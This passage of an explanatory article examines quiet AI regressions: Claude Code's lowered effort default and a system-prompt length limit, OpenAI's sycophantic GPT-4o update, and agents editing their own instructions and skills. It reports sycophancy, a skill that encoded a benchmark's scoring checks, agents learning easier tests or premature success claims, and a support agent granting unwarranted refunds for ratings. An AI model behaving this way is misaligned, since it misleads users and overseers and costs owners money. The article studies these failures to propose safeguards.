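| Clearing of old reasoning from idle sessions | Code with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | 15 |
| Limits on the length of responses | Line in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | 4 |

The setting is called "effort", and a higher value generally gives better results but takes longer. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits for most tasks, and a message in the program explained the trade-off. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. It then restored the default to high for most models and set it even higher for its newest model, Opus 4.7.

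The problem went unnoticed for only part of the 34 days. Anthropic spent much of the period deciding whether the complaints justified reversing the change. Medium effort was a valid setting with a known drawback, and Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind.

The length limit is the clearest example of a prose edit with an unintended effect. Opus 4.7 tended to write more than earlier models, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. The line looks harmless. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no decline in the evaluations it ran, and released it with the new model on 16 April.

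Engineers found the fault only when they investigated the complaints. They removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line in its release of 20 April. It had added the line alongside other prompt changes and says that the combination hurt coding quality, so the effect of the line alone is uncertain.

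Anthropic had written the line to curb a habit of the new model, but it affected older models. The company has since added guidance to its CLAUDE.md telling engineers to apply such changes only to the model they are meant for, so it relies on an instruction file to prevent mistakes in a prompt.

A supplier's own prompt can go through the same release process as its code, unlike a customer's instruction files and skills. Anthropic, for example, restored the old prompt in a new version of Claude Code.

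### Why quiet faults last longer

Cloudflare's alerts caught its December 2025 outage within minutes because servers were returning errors. During its decline, Claude Code kept answering but less carefully, so monitoring failed requests would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic had to rely mainly on user reports, which it says were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

Several other conditions made the search slower:

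- Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.
- Many employees used versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one.
- The caching fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. It had passed human and automated code review as well as several kinds of test, and engineers took over a week to find and confirm it.

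A small decline can add up to a large loss if it lasts. The measure of harm used for outages, traffic affected times minutes, can also cover a decline if it includes the share of quality lost. If a 3% drop in the evaluation meant that affected users lost 3% of the value of the service, four days would cost them the equivalent of

0.03 × 5,760 minutes ≈ 173 minutes

of total outage, or nearly three hours. Visitors to the websites that failed in Cloudflare's December outage lost 25 minutes. The estimate for Claude Code is probably too high, since the 3% comes from the evaluation that revealed the problem and others had shown no decline. It is still large enough that a team shouldn't dismiss a drop of a few per cent just because nothing has crashed.

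Anthropic's new safeguards resemble those for ordinary configuration. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. For changes that might make the model less capable, it will add a period of observation and a gradual release. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version. A gradual release helps only if the evaluations can detect a small decline in the first group of users, so the broader evaluations matter more than the slower release.

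### OpenAI's model update of April 2025

Quiet faults also occur when the model itself changes and nobody has edited a prompt. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to a combination of changes in training, one of which rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

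As the equivalent of a canary release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The results were good because people liked the flattery. Other evaluations also looked good, but none of those that decided a release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers said it felt slightly off.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Its engineers edited the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Editing the prompt was the faster fix, as a configuration change often is during a server outage.

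Problems caused by a prompt are also easier to diagnose than problems caused by training. Anthropic's engineers could remove one sentence, run the evaluations again and see what changed. OpenAI had combined several training changes in one model, and a week after the release it could say only that each "may have played a part". Its engineers could not edit the flattery out of the finished model, so they replaced it.

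## Agents that change their own instructions

In the incidents with Grok, Claude Code and ChatGPT, a company's staff or its software made the change. Some agents also make *self-edits*, which are changes to their own instruction files, skills or stored notes. Several research groups have measured clear gains in agents' performance from self-edits, but these edits often go through fewer checks than other configuration changes.

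### The self-edit loop

Suppose a project's tests fail and a coding agent cannot see why. The loop might run like this:

1. The agent acts. It deletes the project's cache, a store of saved intermediate results, and runs the tests again.
2. It judges the result. The tests pass, so it counts the attempt as a success.
3. It writes a lesson in its notes: "Delete the cache before running tests."
4. In later sessions, it reads the lesson and follows it.

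If an agent adds a lesson such as "clear the cache" to its instructions without noting where it applies, the lesson could save time for months in one project but waste a day in another whose cache takes all night to rebuild.

Systems divide the work of updating instructions in different ways. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses three copies of one model. One attempts tasks, another draws lessons from the attempts, and the third turns the lessons into short entries for a growing list. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), which describes common designs for agents that use skills, puts a validation step between the lesson and the library, so that rejected changes never reach later runs. By default, Trace2Skill merges lessons from many runs into a skill without using validation to choose among them.

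### What a self-edit skips

An ordinary configuration change has an author separate from the system that reads it. When an agent edits its own instructions, the same model often acts, judges the outcome and writes the new instruction. If it misunderstands why an attempt worked, it will probably write that misunderstanding into the instruction. Programs also wrote the faulty configuration at Cloudflare and AWS, but they followed fixed code that engineers could review in advance, whereas a model can write any sentence.

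An ordinary change is also released at a specific time, which gives investigators a place to start. An agent may edit its notes at the end of any session without a release, so a team looking into a sudden problem might find nothing in its release log for that week. Anthropic's engineers needed weeks to trace Claude Code's decline to three changes, and an agent that writes a lesson after every task could make hundreds of changes in the same period.

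Often no one reviews these edits either. A developer can review an agent's edits to a shared CLAUDE.md file if the project keeps it in version control, but the agent's private notes may never appear in a diff. *SkillWiki* (2026) describes a skill library that monitors its own skills, flags those that are failing or out of date, proposes repairs, and sends them through an "autonomous governance workflow". Most private notes get less checking than that, but software does the checking, and a person may never read the change.

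### One edit for every agent

A bad lesson in an agent's private notes affects only that agent. In a shared skill library, it can affect every agent that uses the library, so an agent's edit can have the same reach as a global configuration push. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a system in which a cloud service stores skills and keeps them consistent across devices and agents. If 500 agents share a library and each does 20 tasks a day, a bad private lesson can affect 20 tasks a day and a bad shared one up to 10,000.

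Sharing also makes faults harder to trace, because an agent may fail after reading a lesson that another agent wrote during unrelated work. If each of the 500 agents added one lesson a week, the library would change about 70 times a day. A person could read that many lessons but not test them all.

Public skill libraries are also growing quickly. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills, up from 37,000 in January 2026, although some appear in more than one of its sources. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) traced the histories of 3,159 skills in 856 code repositories and found that most revisions changed a rule or a procedure. Not all of those revisions are self-edits, but they can affect any agent that uses the skills.

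### Instructions written before any experience

No public dataset seems to count production outages caused by agents editing their own instructions. The evidence comes from experiments, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Benchmarks can show whether self-written instructions help or hurt, but not how often they cause problems in live systems.

The simplest experiments ask a model to write instructions before it starts the work. Many coding agents have a command that studies a project and writes an instruction file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 less-known ones. The developers of the less-known projects had written their own instruction files, so on those tasks the researchers could compare agents given no file, a model-written file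 or the developers' file.

Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the well-known projects and by 2 points on the others, while developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could easily be due to chance. The direct comparison between developers' files and models' files came closest to a clear result, with a 3.8% probability that chance alone would produce a gap that large. However, the researchers ran four such comparisons, and a strict correction for that would require a probability below 1.25%. Their introduction gives the gap as 7%, which may be a relative difference, since their results imply about 4.4 points.

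The effect on cost was much clearer. Model-written files made tasks 20% to 23% more expensive, because agents read more files and ran more tests. The agents also followed the instructions in the files. For example, they used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. If agents follow useless instructions this closely, they will probably follow harmful ones too.

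Li and colleagues ran a similar test on skills. Their benchmark has 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and software, each with skills that people wrote independently and reviewers checked. In a separate condition, an agent wrote its own skills in one session, with orders not to solve the task, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

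| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Every agent scored lower with skills it had written itself than with no skills. A few runs with self-written skills are missing, but even if all of them had succeeded, each agent would still have scored at least about seven points lower than it did without skills.

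The reasons for the drop are less clear. The researchers examined some runs in detail, and in 10 of the 12 that used Codex or Gemini CLI, the agent never looked at the skills. Unread skills should not change the success rate, so they cannot explain a loss of 11 points. The researchers chose extreme cases, so those runs may be unrepresentative. Otherwise, something else in the set-up lowered the scores. With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the session before the agent produced an answer.

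When agents did use their skills, they sometimes trusted them too much. In a task about a scanned object, a self-written skill stated emphatically that the measurements were in millimetres, and the agent's answer was off by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against that assumption. But the researchers later changed the scoring to accept the millimetre reading, which weakens the example.

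*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a smaller drop on an earlier version of the benchmark, where agents scored 1.3 points lower on average with self-written skills than with none. The tasks and models have changed since, so the larger drop doesn't show that models have become worse at writing skills. In both versions, the agent wrote its skills without seeing whether they worked, so neither tests the full loop of writing, testing and revising them.

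### Lessons drawn from results

Agents can do better by learning from their own attempts, but the results depend on how they save the lessons. Zhang, Hu and colleagues studied an existing method in which a model rewrites all of its notes after each task. They used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. After 60 tasks, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model shrank the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without any notes.

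One rewrite erased more than 99% of the text and left the agent performing worse than when it started, a failure the researchers call context collapse. This is a single case study that they use to argue for their own method, so it does not show how often notes collapse. The mechanism is plausible, though, and a simple validator that rejects any edit removing more than half of a file would have stopped this rewrite.

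Their own method keeps the notes as a list of separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. The model proposes new or changed items, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so no single edit can replace the whole list. This method beat strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% across agent tasks and 8.6% in finance. It could learn without correct answers by using signals such as whether a program ran. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that lets an agent revise both the notes and the procedure for writing them. It reports higher accuracy than Zhang, Hu and colleagues' method on the tasks used for learning, with 4.8 times fewer trial runs.

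*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) added single lessons to an agent's memory and compared it with the same agent without them. Lessons often helped on similar tasks but did harm where they didn't apply, and vague, broad lessons did the most harm. Errors also built up as agents saved one lesson after another, especially if they kept every lesson that improved performance on the task it came from. Narrowing a lesson's scope repaired many of the harmful ones. In the cache example, adding "in this project" to the lesson would remove most of the danger.

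Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, measured the same problem in simulated trading. Agents built on a fixed model learned from five trading episodes, and after each one the researchers froze a copy of the agent's notes or skills and tested it on new episodes. Some tests used similar market conditions, while others changed how the agent saw the market or whom it traded against. These are the results for the five methods that edit skills, as gains over an agent that never learns, on the benchmark's own scale:

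| Method | Similar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.82 | +0.29 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 |
| SkillGrad | +0.56 | −0.38 |
| SkillX | +0.25 | −0.09 |

All five methods helped under similar conditions, but three did worse than no learning once conditions changed. SkillBoost comes from the same research team as the benchmark, so its lead needs independent confirmation. Trace2Skill also improved results under both conditions, although by default it does not use validation to select lessons, so skipping that check does not always produce bad skills.

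Average scores can hide rare, large losses, and so can a count of how often performance falls. When agents went on to learn other kinds of trading, SkillOpt's performance on the original kind fell in 20.8% of runs, slightly less often than for the agent that never learned. But the worst tenth of its losses averaged 12.7, against 7.5 for that agent.

Agents also struggled to drop a rule that had stopped working. When the researchers reversed a market pattern the agent had learned, no method reliably corrected the agent's rule after two contrary episodes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes the same problem with skills. A procedure that once succeeded stays in the agent's library, and the agent reuses it after the environment has changed because nothing tests it again.

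### Drift in memory, tools and workflow

A self-edit can also make an agent better at its job but less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent collect lessons from three rounds of ordinary bug-fixing. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before it had any lessons and 54.4% afterwards. The researchers think that agents rely too heavily on past experience. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9%.

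They found similar drift when software optimised an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows. After 20 rounds of optimisation for coding performance, the workflow made three independent attempts and combined them into one answer. This looked harmless, but refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request is often the most harmful.

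Tools became risky when agents reused them. In one of the 25 test cases, an agent was asked to unpack a harmless archive and could write a tool to do it. It then had to unpack another archive that might contain a file path designed to overwrite something important. Across eight models, agents handled the later, riskier task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, either because their tool was insecure or because they used a sound tool carelessly. A language model judged the results. The tested models date from 2025, so current rates may be quite different.

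Tests of ordinary performance would miss this kind of drift. A team that accepts every lesson that improves bug-fixing would be unlikely to notice the fall in refusals unless it also ran safety tests after each round.

### Which safeguards carry over

Diffs carry over well because lessons are text. They are most useful when an agent edits one item at a time, since the diff of a complete rewrite is hard to read. *MindMemOS* keeps a chain of versions for each skill, and *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries that change over time, recommends recording where each skill came from and which permissions it needs. But reviewers still have to guess how the model will act on a lesson.

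Agents can make that guess easier to check by writing lessons that later results can contradict. *Skill-V* (2026) stores each skill as a "contract". When an outcome doesn't match the contract, the system revises the limits on where the skill applies.

Canary tasks, a fixed set of tasks that the agent attempts before and after an edit, carry over in part. Lin and colleagues compared an agent that accepted edits freely with one that accepted them only if they passed validation tests. Requiring the tests cut the rate of harmful edits from 12.4% to 6.2% and improved scores under changed conditions, but the agent missed better edits in 16.5% of cases, up from none. The validation results agreed with later performance only about 56% of the time, with or without this requirement, so it worked mainly by reducing the number of edits accepted. It is still worthwhile for an operator who fears outages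 more than slow improvement.

The choice of canary tasks matters too. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) uses separate hidden tests to catch lessons that fail on their own kind of task and lessons that work there but break something else. The tests need to stay hidden from the agent. In the best result for self-written skills in *SkillsBench*, the agent had written its skill inside the environment used for scoring, and the skill listed the exact page elements the scoring program would check. A canary that used the same task would have approved this skill, even though it was only an answer key for one website.

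Keeping a last known good copy of the notes is easy, but deciding which copy was good is harder. A bad lesson may do no visible harm for weeks, and restoring the version from before it also discards every useful lesson added since. Engineers can avoid this by removing only the bad lesson, if they can find it. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) mixed harmful and irrelevant skills with helpful ones and tested whether two methods could tell them apart. Its own method judged all five of the helpful and harmful skills correctly, while the other method got two of the five wrong. Each method ran only once, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

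Regular clean-ups may also help. *SkillOps* (2026) tested a system that removes faulty and duplicate skills from a library. During the test, the library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills and the share of degraded ones rose from 15% to 90%. The system still completed 80.5% of tasks, more than 31 percentage points ahead of the next best method. However, its developers designed the test themselves, and few real libraries are likely to be 90% degraded.

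Automatic rollback is the hardest safeguard to carry over to agents because it needs a health signal, and an agent may write the measure of its own success. A server's error rate comes from outside the configuration file, so a bad setting cannot change how engineers count errors. But if an agent writes both a program and its tests, it can learn to write easier tests. If it reports whether it finished a task, a lesson that makes it declare success too early will raise its recorded success rate. Although user ratings come from outside the agent, it can learn to earn them in ways that harm its owner.

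The signal should therefore come from a system the agent cannot edit, such as hidden tests, payment records or human review of a random sample. Engineers also need to know which lessons each run used. *MindMemOS* links every run to the skill versions the agent loaded, so engineers can compare runs with and without a suspect lesson.

### A harmful lesson, from detection to rollback

Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered past conversations and their ratings. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten queries. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. According to their logs, shortly before the change the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and then adopted the rule that refunds earn high ratings.

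Suppose the same thing happened at an online shop (the numbers here are invented). The shop's agents share one library and handle 2,000 conversations a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. They normally give refunds in 3% of conversations, and the average refund is $40. The new lesson raises the refund rate to 15%.

An alarm on customer ratings would not go off, because ratings would probably rise. An alarm on refunds, using the shop's payment records, would work. The shop expects 60 refunds a day, and that number varies by about eight by chance, so it sets the limit at 82. With the new lesson, the agents pass the limit after about six hours and 40 minutes. By then they have given about 66 refunds they should have refused, worth roughly $2,660.

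A staged rollout would have reduced the loss. If only 5% of conversations had used the new lesson, the shop would have expected three refunds a day from them and might have set the limit at eight. The alarm would have taken longer to go off, a little over 14 hours, but the agents would have issued only about seven bad refunds by then, worth just under $300.

The shop's engineers can then undo the lesson:

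1. They stop all agents from writing to the library, so that the lesson cannot return during the repair.
2. They look at the conversations with unusual refunds and find the lesson that those runs had in common.
3. They remove it, along with any lessons that agents wrote while following it. They also remove the rated conversations that taught it, because the agents could otherwise learn it again.
4. They restart any open sessions that have already loaded the lesson.
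5. They run canary tasks with customers who should get refunds and customers who should not, and then allow new lessons again.

The library has been restored, but the refunds have already been paid. The shop can ask 66 customers to return $40 each, but the lost goodwill would probably outweigh the money recovered. Some agents may also have told customers that the shop always gives such refunds, and those customers may expect one next time. Other agents might have sent emails, deleted files or changed another company's records, and restoring a notes file would not reverse any of that.

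A limit on the action itself protects the shop better than a warning in the instructions. Shao and colleagues tested such a warning in four areas, including customer service, by telling agents that memories were for reference only. Unsafe responses fell only from 71.8% to 51.4%. If the payment system required a person's approval after the 70th refund of the day, the agents could not exceed that number unnoticed, whatever they had learned.
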